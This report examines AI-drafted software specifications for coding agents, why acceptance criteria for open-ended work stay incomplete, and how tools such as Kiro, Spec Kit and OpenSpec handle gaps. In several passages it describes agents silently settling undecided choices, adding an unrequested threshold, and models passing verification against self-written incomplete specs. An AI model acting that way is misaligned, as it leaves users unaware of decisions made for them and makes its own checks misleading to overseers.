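# AI-drafted specifications and the incompleteness of written criteria for agent work

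## The claim that written criteria are always incomplete

A software specification, or spec, is a document that states what a program must do. For most of the history of computing, its readers were programmers. Since 2025 developers have increasingly written specs for coding agents such as Cursor and Claude Code, AI systems that edit files, run commands and test their own work with little human intervention. The developer gives the agent a spec, usually a Markdown text file, and the agent builds from it. Often an AI system has drafted the spec as well. Writing a spec, a plan and a task list before the agent writes code is called spec-driven development, and tools such as Kiro, Spec Kit and OpenSpec organise it into steps.

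Specs usually contain acceptance criteria, the written conditions that finished work must meet before anyone accepts it. *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (Weber, Zimmermann and Franceschetti, 2026) gives an example from an exam-grading program that Weber built with a coding agent. An AI component in the program proposes a score for each answer. One criterion requires the program to record no score and leave the question pending until the teacher takes an explicit action. Anyone can check this by opening the program, doing nothing, and looking for a recorded score.

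Much of what people want from software is open-ended, meaning that many different results could satisfy the request, and telling a good one from a poor one takes judgement about what the work is for. Designing a report that helps a student understand a grade is open-ended, whereas sorting a list of numbers is not, because one sentence defines the right answer for every list.

### The thesis and its four grounds

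The incompleteness thesis is the claim that written criteria for open-ended work always leave out something that decides whether the result is good, so a result can meet every written criterion and still be bad. The thesis doesn't concern most omissions, which are harmless because any choice would do or because any competent person would make the same one.

Economists and legal scholars reached a similar view of contracts long before anyone applied it to AI. A complete contract would specify what each party owes in every possible situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a seller who promises 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Neither party means that the seller must deliver after a hurricane has wiped out the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas, but the promise omits both exceptions. The paper compares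 why contracts are incomplete with why people misstate the goals they give to AI systems. Some of the reasons are strategic, such as a party keeping quiet to protect a bargaining position. Most of the others also apply to specs, and together with research on software requirements they provide four grounds for the thesis.

One reason written criteria are incomplete is the effort it takes to write them. Somebody has to discover each contingency, decide what should happen in it and find the words, and past some point the likely harm from an omission is too small to justify this work. Contract drafters also leave out terms that are easy to write but expensive to verify.

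Written criteria can also be incomplete because nobody foresaw a case. *The Requirements Iceberg and Various Icepicks Chipping at It*, a set of lecture slides on requirements, distinguishes two sources of faulty behaviour. In the first, the people who wrote the requirements considered a situation but misunderstood it or expressed it badly. In the second, the requirements never mention the situation, and the program does something that nobody planned.

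People also learn what they want by seeing results. Parties to a contract sometimes plan for this by signing an incomplete agreement and renegotiating once they know more. In software it often comes as a surprise. Weber's grading program included a report for students who attend a meeting to review their grades. The acceptance criteria called for a checkbox for each item in the marking scheme. The agent built that and the tests passed, but the report was still wrong because it needed to give feedback that a student could read. After two revisions, it gave explanations in plain prose. Weber was the developer, the user and the expert on grading, so a misunderstanding between customer and programmer cannot explain the gap. Asking for "readable" feedback at the start, as a more careful author might have done, would still have left open most of what the two revisions settled. Building can also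 change the criteria themselves, as Swartout and Balzer (1982) argued in *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation*.

The remaining ground is that some standards are tacit, meaning that people apply them without stating them and sometimes cannot state them. Sawyer, Gervasi and Nuseibeh (2011), in *Unknown knowns*, describe several ways in which a customer can withhold knowledge from a requirements analyst. The customer may do so deliberately for some advantage, not realise that the knowledge is worth passing on, be unable to put it into words, or not know that they hold it. Breaux and Singhal (2026), in *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering*, argue that language models will probably answer questions about unexpressed needs badly, because the models learn from what people have recorded and such needs are unlikely to be included. They infer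 this from how models perform on other poorly documented subjects and did not measure it directly. *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), a study of developers working alongside an agent, does report the problem in practice. The agent was sometimes a poor collaborator because it lacked the knowledge a developer gains from experience with a particular codebase.

### The cost version and the in-principle version

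Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield write that contracts between people are "usually, and maybe necessarily, incomplete". Usually incomplete and necessarily incomplete are different claims, but people arguing about specs often conflate them.

On the cost version of the thesis, somebody could write a complete list of criteria, but it would cost more than it saves. On the in-principle version, nobody can write some of the criteria beforehand because nobody yet knows them or can put them into words. The ground of cost supports the cost version. Tacit standards and learning by seeing support the in-principle version, at least when the knowledge is out of reach and the customer hasn't just forgotten to mention it. Unforeseen cases can support either version. Somebody could have found some of them by spending an afternoon looking, but no search today could find others, such as the effects of a law that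 parliament will pass next year.

Cheap AI drafting directly threatens only the cost version, which fails if the price of a complete list falls far enough. The in-principle version does not depend on prices, because even a free and tireless writer cannot write down a preference that nobody has formed. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026), a paper on how to gain justified confidence in software, makes a similar point about tacit knowledge, that context an AI tool cannot reach cannot affect what the tool produces. Drafting may have an indirect effect, since reading a draft could prompt people to notice wishes they had never put into words, but that change would be in the readers and would depend on their reading the draft.

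The claim may still hold even when it rests on the effort needed to write complete criteria. AI has made drafting easier, along with some of the search for contingencies. But that effort has always included deciding what should happen in each case and checking that it does, and both may remain laborious.

If written criteria are incomplete only because writing them takes too much effort, specs drafted with AI should leave out less and less that matters. If they are incomplete in principle, some gaps should remain however much drafting is done. Those gaps should mostly concern preference and judgement, while forgotten cases should become rare.

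### One request and ten unstated decisions

Claudino, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development*, describe what happens when someone asks for a "fast" database query. A colleague will probably ask how fast, under what load, and how anyone will check the result. A coding agent may instead supply its own answers and return code that appears to do what the person wanted. One developer they interviewed complained that the agent was "making a decision even if I don't".

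A one-sentence request can leave many decisions unstated, meaning choices that the work requires but the request does not settle. Suppose the head of sales at a mid-sized company asks a coding agent to add a button that exports the company's customer records to a spreadsheet file, and gives no further instructions. Her request leaves at least these ten decisions unstated.

| Unstated decision | Why it matters | Ground it illustrates |
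|---|---|---|
| Does the file include deleted customers? | The database may keep their records for the accountants, and a mailing based on the file would then reach people who asked the company to forget them. | Cost |
| Which employees may use the button? | One click puts every customer's contact details into a file that anyone can copy. | Cost |
| Which time zone do the dates use? | An order from late on 31 March in one office falls in April in another. | Cost |
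| What happens above the size limit? | A Microsoft Excel worksheet holds 1,048,576 rows, and the remaining customers may be missing when she opens the file. | Unforeseen cases |
| How does the file store postcodes? | Spreadsheet programs tend to read 02134 as a number and drop the zero. | Unforeseen cases |
| What if a customer's name begins with an equals sign? | The spreadsheet program may treat the name as a formula and run it. | Unforeseen cases |
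| Does a customer with three addresses take up one row or three? | Three rows spoil a count of customers, and one row is awkward for a mailing list. | Learning by seeing |
| Does she want the records at all, or totals by region? | She may find out only when she opens the file and faces forty thousand rows. | Learning by seeing |
| Who counts as a customer? | Her staff skip test accounts and the founder's relatives without ever having made a rule of it. | Tacit standards |
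| Which staff remarks are too frank to leave the company? | Experienced colleagues recognise them on sight and would struggle to define them. | Tacit standards |

She or a colleague could settle each of the decisions about deleted customers, access and time zones in a minute if anyone asked. They are left out of the criteria because there are dozens more like them, such as the order of the columns, the name of the file and the language of the headings, and writing them all down would take too much work.

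The sorting also depends on who is doing the work. A developer who has once lost rows to the size limit will think of it the next time, so for that developer the decision moves from unforeseen cases to cost. A language model trained on the code and documentation of many export features is in roughly the same position. It can plausibly raise all six decisions under cost and unforeseen cases without consulting anyone at the company. Answering them is harder. For example, whether deleted customers belong in the file depends on what the head of sales wants it for, which the model can't learn from general knowledge about exports.

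To find gaps of this kind, *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) recommends giving a spec to two engineers, or to two independent language models, and comparing the visible behaviour of the two programs. Any difference points to an ambiguity in the spec. Two agents working from the one-sentence request might well disagree about deleted customers or the layout of addresses, which would show that the request left those decisions open. Agreement is weaker evidence, because two models might share a habit, such as always writing dates in Greenwich time, and so agree on something that nobody decided. Two agents working from Weber's acceptance criteria would presumably both have built the checkboxes, and both reports would have missed the need.

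### Fifty years of specifications, and what changed in 2025

Software engineers have argued since at least 1970 about how much to write down before building. In Breaux and Singhal's short history, Winston Royce objected that year to the "waterfall" process because nobody experienced the requirements, rather than just analysing them, until testing. In the late 1980s, Barry Boehm's spiral model added prototypes and risk analysis. The agile movement of the late 1990s went further by cutting requirements down to user stories, brief statements of what a user wants to do, and relying on developers' expertise for the rest. One can read this as teams accepting that written requirements are always incomplete and counting on people to fill the gaps.

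Researchers had meanwhile tried to define a complete specification. In *Four dark corners of requirements engineering* (1997), Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson separated the machine, which is the computer system a project will build, from the environment, which is the part of the real world the project concerns. They held that requirements are about the environment. Zave writes that this framework makes it possible to determine exactly when requirements work is finished. Jackson (1997) gives a usable standard in *The meaning of requirements*, where a specification gives the implementer enough information to build the machine without any further knowledge of the environment. The request for an export fails this standard because the agent would need to know why the company keeps deleted customers and whom the sales team counts as a customer. Few specs written for human programmers needed to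 meet it, because a programmer usually knows something about the environment and can ask about the rest. According to *Unpacking tacit knowledge for requirements engineering* (Gervasi, Gacitua and colleagues, 2013), people can leave things unsaid as long as they share an understanding of what they leave unsaid.

In practice, specs had three persistent problems. They took a lot of work to write, because someone had to interview the people concerned and turn their answers into exact prose. They went out of date, because a developer who adds a column to the export has no pressing reason to edit a document as well. They were also hard to trace, and few people could say which code satisfied which requirement. *An analysis of the requirements traceability problem* (Gotel and Finkelstein, 1994) drew on empirical studies with more than 100 practitioners and found that most tracing problems concerned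 a requirement's history before it entered the spec, including where it had come from. A coding agent creates the same difficulty when it makes choices without reporting them. Once the export exists, nobody may be able to tell whether the head of sales or the agent decided to exclude deleted customers.

In 2025, developers began writing specs for AI agents to read. In *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent takes in plain language directly, so a spec no longer has to be in a formal notation, and a developer can produce one in minutes by talking to the agent that will do the building. The effort that kept most projects from writing specs first "may no longer apply". Developers have taken up the practice. Agarwal and colleagues found 470,795 spec files in 73,030 public repositories (shared stores of project code)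 on GitHub, and the first version of 99.7% of those files dates from 2025 or later. The counts overstate adoption somewhat, because a single account that generates apps automatically owns 13,749 of the repositories. The search also left out files from before 2024, so the percentage cannot show how common specs were in earlier decades.

Omissions also become more dangerous when an AI system replaces a developer as the spec's reader. *The Specification Paradox* (2026) argues that an experienced developer may question a contradictory or incomplete spec, whereas an AI system may produce a plausible program that follows the flawed document. Specs have thus become much easier to write just as people have become less likely to notice the gaps in them.

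There are three views on whether written criteria are still always incomplete once an AI system can draft them. The first is that easy drafting makes complete specs possible, because most of what specs used to omit was merely tedious to write down. The second is that AI drafting fills the gaps with decisions that nobody consciously made, and people read the text too shallowly to catch them. The third is that no document written beforehand can be complete, because people settle what they intend only during building.

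## How an AI-drafted specification is made and used

The head of sales who wants an export button could give a coding agent her one-sentence request and wait for the code. In spec-driven development, the agent first writes several documents, each of which gives someone a chance to settle a decision that her request left open. The names of these documents vary by tool, but most tools follow roughly the same steps.

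| Step | Who writes | What the person does | Resulting file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The person | Describes what they want and why | None, only a chat message |
| Clarifying questions | The agent | Answers them | None, because the answers go into the requirements |
| Requirements | The agent | Reviews, corrects and approves them | requirements.md in Kiro, spec.md in Spec Kit, proposal.md and one or more spec.md files in OpenSpec |
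| Design or plan | The agent | Reviews the technical approach | design.md in Kiro and OpenSpec, plan.md in Spec Kit |
| Task list | The agent | Adjusts it and starts the work | tasks.md in all three |
| Implementation | The agent | Watches, or reviews the changes afterwards | Code |
| Checks | The agent, mostly as tests | Decides whether to accept the work | Test files or a report |

### From a request to finished code

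The request can be very short. Yanchuleff's *From chat to specs* describes a Kiro project that begins with a one-sentence request for a task management app for small teams. GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025), the post that introduced Spec Kit, advises people to focus on what they want and why, and to leave technical details for later.

The agent can also draw on standing files about the project. Böckeler (2025), in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, distinguishes these files, which apply to every session, from specs, which matter only for work on the feature they describe. Kiro's standing files cover the product, its technology and its code structure by default, and Spec Kit has a "constitution" of principles that apply to every change. If the company's standing files say that all dates use head-office time, the agent can settle the export's time zone without asking.

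In some workflows, the agent asks the person questions before drafting anything. Kiro's *Specs just got faster (and smarter)* describes a mode in which the agent scans the project's code and then asks about scope and constraints, ambiguities in the description, choices between implementations, and the general direction of the feature. In Kiro's standard workflow, the agent drafts the requirements straight from the prompt, and the person corrects the draft.

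The agent writes most of the requirements document, which contains user stories, acceptance criteria, edge cases and error handling. According to Kiro's *Requirements-First Workflow*, the person should then check it for completeness, add any missing scenarios or edge cases, and confirm it when it meets their needs.

The next step is a design, which covers architecture, data models, error handling and testing strategy. This step can create new decisions that the specification leaves unstated. Suppose the design for the export has the server save the file and send the user a link. Because of that seemingly technical choice, somebody has to decide how long a file full of contact details stays on the server, and there was no reason to cover this in the requirements.

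The agent then divides the design into tasks. In the Kiro project that Böckeler tried, each task ended with the numbers of the requirements it served. A reader could trace a requirement to its tasks, but not to the person or agent that decided on it.

When someone starts the implementation, Kiro works out which tasks depend on each other and groups the independent ones into waves. Kiro's *Specs* explains that tasks within a wave run at the same time. The agent decides whatever the documents leave open as it writes the code. Afterwards it usually runs tests, many of which it wrote from the acceptance criteria.

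### Kiro, Spec Kit, OpenSpec and plan modes

The tools differ most in how firmly they make a person stop and approve. Kiro, a product of Amazon Web Services, waits for confirmation after the requirements and again after the design. People who already have an architecture in mind can start with the design and have the agent derive the requirements from it. Kiro's *Quick Spec* describes a mode without approvals, in which the person answers clarifying questions and the agent then writes all three files in one pass, bringing the person straight to the task list. Kiro recommends this mode for well-understood features and rapid prototypes, and the standard workflow for unfamiliar or high-stakes work. The head of sales could therefore start the implementation after answering a few questions, without opening the requirements.

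GitHub's *Spec Kit*, a set of templates and commands for use with about 30 coding agents, gives the current order of steps. A team writes the constitution once per project, then runs a separate command for each step, to specify, plan, break the plan into tasks and implement them. GitHub recommends running an optional command, clarify, before the plan. Each step produces a Markdown file that the next step uses. The workflow pauses after each step until a person types the next command, and it requires no other approval.

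OpenSpec, a tool from Fission AI, is built around changes to existing software. Each change gets its own folder, containing a proposal, a design, a task list and one or more change specs. A change spec lists only the requirements that the change adds, modifies, removes or renames. Mintlify's *Delta Specs*, a guide to this format, uses a folder named "add-csv-export" as an example. A separate set of documents, the capability specs, describes the current behaviour of the whole system, with one document for each part. When the work is finished, someone archives the change, and the tool merges its change specs into the capability specs.

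OpenSpec recommends review as part of its cycle but does not require approval, and it calls its documents "enablers, not gates". If the agent decided to exclude deleted customers and nobody noticed, the archiving step merges that decision into the capability specs. OpenSpec's glossary defines these specs as the system's "current, agreed behavior", so the decision would be recorded as agreed even though nobody had agreed to it.

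Cursor and Claude Code also have plan modes, in which the agent proposes a plan and the person can correct it before the agent edits any code. This is lighter than the other practices because it doesn't depend on a fixed set of requirement files. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that it may bring much of the same benefit. If specs help mainly because developers work out their goals before delegating, any planning beforehand should help too, though they did not test this. They also can't tell from their corpus how common plan modes are, because they searched for files named spec.md or specs.md and for Kiro's folders, which would miss a plan that stayed in a chat.

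### Markers, questions and consistency checks

These tools include several devices for finding gaps in a first draft. The simplest is a marker, "NEEDS CLARIFICATION", which Spec Kit's agent can write beside a point that the request does not settle, so that a reader can search for it. But the agent marks only the choices it recognises. If it assumes that dates should use Greenwich time, the draft states this in an ordinary sentence with no marker.

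Spec Kit's clarify command asks the person directly about the open points. Panaversity's *Analyze & Clarify*, a guide to the toolkit, describes a series of up to five multiple-choice questions. If each question covered one decision, a single round would miss at least five of the ten decisions in the export example. Multiple-choice questions are quick to answer, but the model writes the choices. A question about who counts as a customer might offer "all accounts" or "accounts with an order in the past year". It would be unlikely to offer "everyone except the founder's relatives", and the head of sales might pick an answer without remembering the relatives.

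Once the task list is complete, Spec Kit's analyze command checks the spec, the plan and the tasks for consistency. According to Mintlify's guide, it looks for problems including contradictions, duplicate requirements, inconsistent terminology and requirements that no task covers. The command reports problems without editing the files, and the person has to approve any repair.

Kiro's equivalent runs earlier and checks only the requirements. According to Kiro's *Analyze Requirements*, it looks for vague language, such as "large files", that two programmers would implement differently. It also looks for requirements that cannot all hold at once, references to things the document never defines, and missing edge cases, such as two people changing the same record. The agent presents each finding as a question with suggested fixes, and the person can choose one, type another answer or dismiss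 the question. Amazon added the feature in May 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2026), and it remains optional. Kiro especially recommends it after a Quick Spec session, when nobody has reviewed the requirements by hand.

The two kinds of analysis miss different problems. Comparing the three documents can show that the plan omits something in the spec, but if the same agent left deleted customers out of all three, the documents are consistent and the comparison finds nothing. Kiro's search for missing edge cases could catch that omission, but Kiro gives no figure for how many such gaps it finds.

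### Five acceptance criteria for the export button

Kiro's requirements use EARS, the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax, a set of sentence patterns that Mavin and three co-authors published in 2009. In the pattern that Kiro's *Feature Specs* prescribes, each requirement names a condition or event and then states what the system shall do. An agent drafting requirements for the export button might produce these five:

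1. When a user clicks "Export customers", the system shall create a spreadsheet file with one row for each customer.
2. When a user without the sales manager role opens the customer page, the system shall hide the export button.
3. When a customer record has the status "deleted", the system shall leave it out of the file.
4. When an export contains more than 10,000 customers, the system shall prepare the file in the background and email the user a link.
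5. When a customer's name begins with an equals sign, the system shall store the name in the file as plain text.

Of the ten decisions listed, four of these settle the ones about addresses, access, deleted customers and formulas. The answers are sensible, but the head of sales gave none of them. She might want deleted customers in the file if she is trying to find out why people leave.

Nobody asked for the 10,000-customer threshold in the fourth criterion. Large exports can be slow, so preparing them in the background is reasonable, and many such programs use a round figure like 10,000. But if the company has forty thousand customers, every full export will exceed the threshold. The head of sales will click her button, see no file, and have to wait for an email, even though a test with 10,001 customers would pass.

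Kiro claims four advantages for EARS: clarity, testability, traceability and completeness. The example supports the testability claim, because anyone can create the condition and look for the result. EARS also makes the invented number easier to spot than a sentence such as "the system handles large exports efficiently" would, if someone reads the criterion and knows how many customers there are.

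The claim that the format makes specifications complete is weaker. Kiro's argument is that it encourages people to think through all conditions and behaviours. The pattern requires a condition in every sentence, but it can't prompt people to write a requirement they haven't thought of, such as one about staff remarks too frank to share outside the company. Weber's checkbox criterion would have fitted the pattern and still led to the wrong report.

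### Spec-first, spec-anchored and spec-as-source

People use the term "spec-driven development" for practices that treat the specification very differently once the code exists. Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, tried three tools in September 2025 and distinguished three levels of spec-driven development.

At the spec-first level, someone writes a spec before the code and uses it for the current task. The team can delete the export's spec once the button works. At the spec-anchored level, the team keeps the spec and edits it whenever the feature changes, for example when someone adds a column to the file. At the spec-as-source level, people edit only the spec, and an agent generates the code from it. Every approach Böckeler found was at least spec-first, but many left open what should happen to the spec later.

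The levels require different degrees of completeness. With a spec-first document, the agent settles an unstated decision once, and the code then preserves it. If people edit only the spec and regenerate the code, the agent may settle the same decision differently the next time. Böckeler saw this happen with a Tessl tool that was still in private beta. The tool paired each spec with one code file and marked that file as one people should not edit. When she generated code several times from the same spec, the results varied, and she had to make the spec more and more specific to get repeatable code.

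She judged Kiro and Spec Kit to be mostly spec-first at the time. Their documentation has since become clearer. According to Agarwal and colleagues' comparison, Kiro now keeps an up-to-date spec for each feature, while Spec Kit leaves the choice to the team, which has been documented only since June 2026. OpenSpec is spec-anchored by design because it keeps its capability specs current and also stores every archived change.

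### How developers use the tools

Agarwal and colleagues combined three sources to find out how people actually work with spec-driven development tools, since documentation shows only how the makers intend people to work. They analysed 154 Reddit posts and comments, 99 of which were relevant to spec-driven development. Between May and September 2026, they interviewed 21 practitioners, of whom 8 had built and released a tool of their own (the tool makers) and 13 had not (the tool users). The third source was SpecMine, their corpus of spec files from GitHub.

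The corpus mixes maintained software with homework and abandoned experiments, so the closer study covers only 266 repositories. Each used a recognisable tool, had an open-source licence and at least ten stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks), and recorded at least ten commits, or saved changes, to its specs. The repositories held 36,890 specs, including some from a separate search for Kiro's files.

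Many more projects have tried the tools than have shown sustained use. Kiro's requirements files appear in 12,497 repositories but in only 13 of the 266. For Spec Kit the numbers are 10,619 and 71, and for OpenSpec 8,926 and 165. Most of the Kiro repositories had too few stars to be included, so these numbers don't measure abandonment. A better indication is that 29.9% of the repositories that used a named tool and had at least ten stars had at most one commit to their specs.

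In the interviews, nearly all 21 participants said that agents drafted their specs, while they supplied the intent and reviewed the result. Repositories cannot confirm this because they record which account saved a file, not whether a person or an agent wrote it. The few participants who wrote specs by hand did so mainly for their most uncertain work. This fits the in-principle version of the thesis, which implies that an agent's draft should help least when the person has not yet worked out what they want.

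The participants also differed in when they gave approval. Seven approved every phase of each change. Ten approved the spec and then let agents build with little supervision, relying on tests and review by other agents. Three specified a whole system before any coding began, sometimes taking months. Only two used a tool with its default settings, so the documented workflow matches few people's daily work.

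Most practitioners used specs selectively. They skipped them for small tasks, bug fixes and throwaway scripts, and one said that an urgent repair to a live system left no time for the process. Some instead wrote a spec when a mistake would have serious consequences. The repositories show a similar preference for larger work. An estimated 82.0% of specs describe new features and 16.5% describe bug fixes, though a spec can count towards both. A project's specs are therefore likely to omit decisions made during quick repairs, even if each spec was complete when the agent wrote it.

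Most tool makers said that a spec should state what to build and leave out how to build it, and users of both OpenSpec and Spec Kit get this advice. Yet an estimated 77.6% of specs contain implementation detail, and in 58.2% it fills a section or more. Three quarters of the specs with such detail name particular classes, functions, file paths, data structures or library versions.

Tool users gave practical reasons for including implementation detail. One team described the method wherever it thought the agent was weak, and another participant supplied error codes that the agent could not have guessed. This detail adds length, so a long spec is not necessarily a complete one. Spec Kit's specs have a median length of 1,286 words, and 88% of them devote at least one section to implementation. A long spec for the export might therefore explain the database query in detail but omit who may click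 the button.

A spec's contents also depend on its template. Among OpenSpec's capability specs, 81% have a section headed "requirements", and half of Spec Kit's feature specs still contain the word "mandatory" from the template's headings. An agent that fills in a template will write something under each heading, even if the person hasn't decided anything about that topic.

The participants differed in how they kept specs, along lines similar to Böckeler's levels. Some updated a spec as the system changed, some added a new one for each change and kept the old ones, and a few threw specs away after building. Most of the tool makers kept their specs current, while the users were split. In the 266 repositories, 81.5% of spec files have only one recorded commit. These commit counts understate how often people revise specs, because moving a file hides its earlier history, and OpenSpec moves a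 change's files whenever someone archives it.

OpenSpec accounts for 78.4% of the specs in the close sample, and its archived changes alone make up just over half. Only 40% of those archived changes give a section or more to implementation detail, partly because OpenSpec puts the design in a separate file. The figure is 75% for Kiro and 88% for Spec Kit, so a sample with less OpenSpec would probably contain more implementation detail.

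The percentages for features and implementation detail are also estimates by a language model. Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled 1,000 documents and had to quote text to support each label. The quotations were nearly always genuine, but the labels may still be wrong. The people Agarwal and colleagues interviewed were volunteers and probably keener on specs than most developers. The sample also covers only public projects, so it is weak evidence about companies like the one that wants the export button, where the code is private and the person asking for the feature may never see the spec.

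## The view that cheap drafting closes the gap

People who think AI drafting closes the gap can accept that specs used to be incomplete because complete ones took too much work to write. In their view, a team can now have a spec that covers nearly everything that matters, because an AI system drafts it in minutes.

Many of them have something to sell. Marc Brooker, who makes the case for Kiro in *Kiro and the future of AI spec-driven software development*, is a vice-president at AWS, which sells it. Laura Tacho, who made a similar argument on a Thoughtworks podcast, also works for AWS. GitHub gives Spec Kit away but sells Copilot, one of the agents that work with Spec Kit. GitHub's owner, Microsoft (2026), promises "faster delivery with better alignment" to teams that define edge cases up front. In *Spec-Driven Development*, Piskala (2026) surveys other companies' tools and doesn't promote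 one of his own.

### The argument in five premises

None of these people sets out the whole argument, but their statements together amount to five premises.

1. Specs were incomplete mainly because writing them was expensive. Notes by Lex's *Spec-First LLM Development*, a developer's personal notes, suggests that teams neglected requirements documents because they were too laborious, and that a language model can now do the labour. DinCoder's *Why Spec-Driven Development?*, the documentation of a small tool, claims that planning a chat system takes over 12 hours by hand and 15 minutes with DinCoder, but cites no measurement.
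2. A model that has seen many similar systems can list edge cases that a person would forget. Tacho describes developers using AI to write a comprehensive spec with "a lot of edge cases, test cases".
3. Correcting a draft is easier than writing one. In Brooker's account, Kiro writes the user stories and the developer can change them before the design begins.
4. An error costs less to fix in a spec than in code. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *SDAD*, a report proposing a framework for agent-built software, argue that mismatches are cheapest to resolve before later documents and code exist.
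5. A new draft costs little when needs change. GitHub describes specs as "living, executable artifacts" that a team goes back to and refines as the project grows.

The argument is most persuasive when the second and third premises are taken together. The head of sales would probably never have thought of a customer whose name begins with an equals sign, but if asked, she can say at once whether deleted customers belong in her file. A model that lists forty conditions and a person who strikes out the wrong ones may produce a better spec together than either would alone.

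GitHub makes a bolder claim in its Spec Kit documentation, which states that when specs generate code, "there is no gap". That refers to the gap between a spec and its code. The incompleteness thesis is about the gap between what people need and what the spec states, and generating code from the spec does not narrow that gap. GitHub is more cautious in *What is Spec-Driven Development?*, which lists the project's goals as experimental.

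### What a draft would add to the export request

The table lists the ten decisions that the head of sales left unstated and marks which ones an AI draft would plausibly cover. The marks are guesses based on how common each problem is in export features.

| Unstated decision | Would a draft cover it? | Where a good answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted customers | Yes | What she wants the file for |
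| Who may use the button | Yes | Company policy |
| Time zone | Yes | The project's standing files, or one question |
| Size limit | Yes | General knowledge of spreadsheets |
| Postcodes | Yes | General knowledge of spreadsheets |
| Names that begin with an equals sign | Yes | General knowledge of spreadsheets |
| Customers with several addresses | Yes | What she wants the file for |
| Full records or regional totals | Unlikely | Her reaction to the finished file |
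| Who counts as a customer | In part, by separating active from inactive accounts | The sales team's habits |
| Remarks too frank to share | In part, by asking whether to include the notes | Her colleagues' judgement |

A draft would plausibly cover seven of the ten. The model can also supply a sensible answer for the three of those seven that are about spreadsheets, but someone at the company still needs to give a quick answer for the other four. Such a draft is a large improvement on a one-sentence request.

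The remaining three decisions are matters of preference and judgement, as the in-principle version predicts. But a draft can sometimes use a blunt rule to avoid having to define a tacit standard. For example, leaving the notes column out of the file would keep every frank remark inside the company without anyone having to define frankness. The sales team would also lose the useful notes, but might well accept that.

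Piskala gives the example of a request to "add photo sharing to my app" and lists the questions it leaves open about file formats, permissions, size limits, storage and compression. Most photo-sharing features raise these questions, so a model should be good at thinking of them. He then gives a four-sentence spec that limits uploads to 10 MB, allows only the uploader to delete a photo, and sets the format, storage and dimensions. He considers this enough to generate code that matches the intent. But the spec omits who may see a photo, which is probably the most important decision in a sharing feature. The omission is easy to miss because everything in the spec is reasonable.

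### The claim of a 50% error reduction

Piskala gives the most striking number in support of this view. He writes that specs refined by people improve AI-generated code, "with controlled studies showing error reductions of up to 50%", but neither of the two sources he cites for this claim is a study.

InfoQ's *Spec Driven Development* (January 2026) is a software architecture essay that uses a simplified order-management service as an example and reports no experiment. Red Hat's *How spec-driven development improves AI coding quality* (2025) is a how-to guide from a company that sells an AI platform. Its closest figure is a target of at least 95% accuracy for agents implementing specs on the first attempt. The 50% figure appears in neither article, so neither gives tasks, models or test dates for it. A study with that result may exist, but Piskala's references do not lead to one.

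The InfoQ essay warns about the second premise. It describes initially trusting tools to handle edge cases, an assumption that it says "failed quickly". The essay still favours spec-driven development but concludes that it relocates complexity rather than removing it. *Understanding Specification-Driven Code Generation with LLMs* (Rosa, Moreno-Lumbreras and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, presents the design of an experiment on the subject and describes the behaviour of language models in such workflows as "poorly understood".

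Piskala also describes an unnamed financial services company whose teams reported a 75% cut in the cycle time for changes to its programming interfaces. The teams wrote the interface specs themselves before building each service, other teams reviewed them, and an automatic check rejected any service that departed from its spec. If the figure is right, it supports the premise that correcting mistakes early takes less work. The case study doesn't mention AI drafting, so it isn't evidence for it.

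### Models that write their own specifications

Piskala describes emerging "self-spec" methods, in which a model writes its own specification from a short prompt, and people review and refine it before an agent writes code from it. Researchers often leave out the human review, which lets them see how much a model can work out alone.

Writing an analysis before the code does seem to help. *SpecCoder* (2026) trained models to turn a problem statement into a structured analysis and then write code from it. The models improved on three collections of difficult programming problems, APPS, CodeContests and xCodeEval. *Aligning Requirement for Large Language Model's Code Generation* (2025) uses a method that reconstructs how the model has understood a request and corrects misunderstandings before coding. The method consistently beat other techniques across four models and five benchmarks. But such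 problems mostly come with a full statement of what the program must do, so the gains are evidence that a model can follow a stated need more accurately after writing out an analysis, not that it can discover an unstated one.

*Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (Qian, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether models leave requirements out. It used formal specifications, which state conditions in mathematical notation so that a program called a verifier can prove that code meets them for every permitted input. The proof covers only the conditions stated in the spec. If a spec for sorting a list requires the result to be in ascending order but doesn't require it to contain the original numbers, a program that always returns an empty list will pass.

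The test had 400 problems, 100 each in C, Java, Rust and Python. For each problem, a model received a short requirement in plain English and the outline of a function. It wrote a formal spec and then code to satisfy that spec. The researchers had drawn up a list of obligations for each problem, which the model never saw. The model succeeded only if its code passed the verifier and its spec covered every obligation on the list.

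Averaged over four models, 71% of the programs passed verification against the model's own spec, but only 44% both passed and had a spec that covered the whole requirement. So more than a third of the passing programs were verified against an incomplete spec. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5, succeeded on about 60% of the problems. When the researchers supplied their own specs instead, its code passed verification on 94% of them. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because a different spec also changes what the code has to prove, but they suggest that the model's specs limited its success more than its coding did.

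Asking the models to be more thorough helped only a little. In one variant, each model listed the separate constraints in the requirement, then checked its spec against the list and the original text. Average coverage of the obligations rose from 72% to 78%, but the share of programs that passed verification fell to 66%, apparently because the fuller specs were harder to satisfy. Overall success rose by less than two percentage points. Letting the models repair code that failed verification brought overall success to 49%, and to 65.5% for Claude Sonnet 5.

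These rates probably do not carry over to Kiro or Spec Kit. Formal notation is harder to write than Markdown, and some failures may have come from translating a correct idea into that notation. But the test was also easier than real work, because each requirement described one small function and there was no client whose habits had to be taken into account. The models still missed obligations, which weakens the claim that thoroughness takes almost no effort once a machine does the writing.

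### Testing the premises

The effort of writing specifications only partly explains their omissions. Piskala's own account is that companies wrote plenty of requirements and design documents, but that these "drift" until nobody trusts them. Keeping documents current also takes labour, so AI could help with that. But an up-to-date spec can still omit something important. Weber's criteria for the grading report specified the wrong thing, and it is not clear that more hours of writing would have revealed the mistake.

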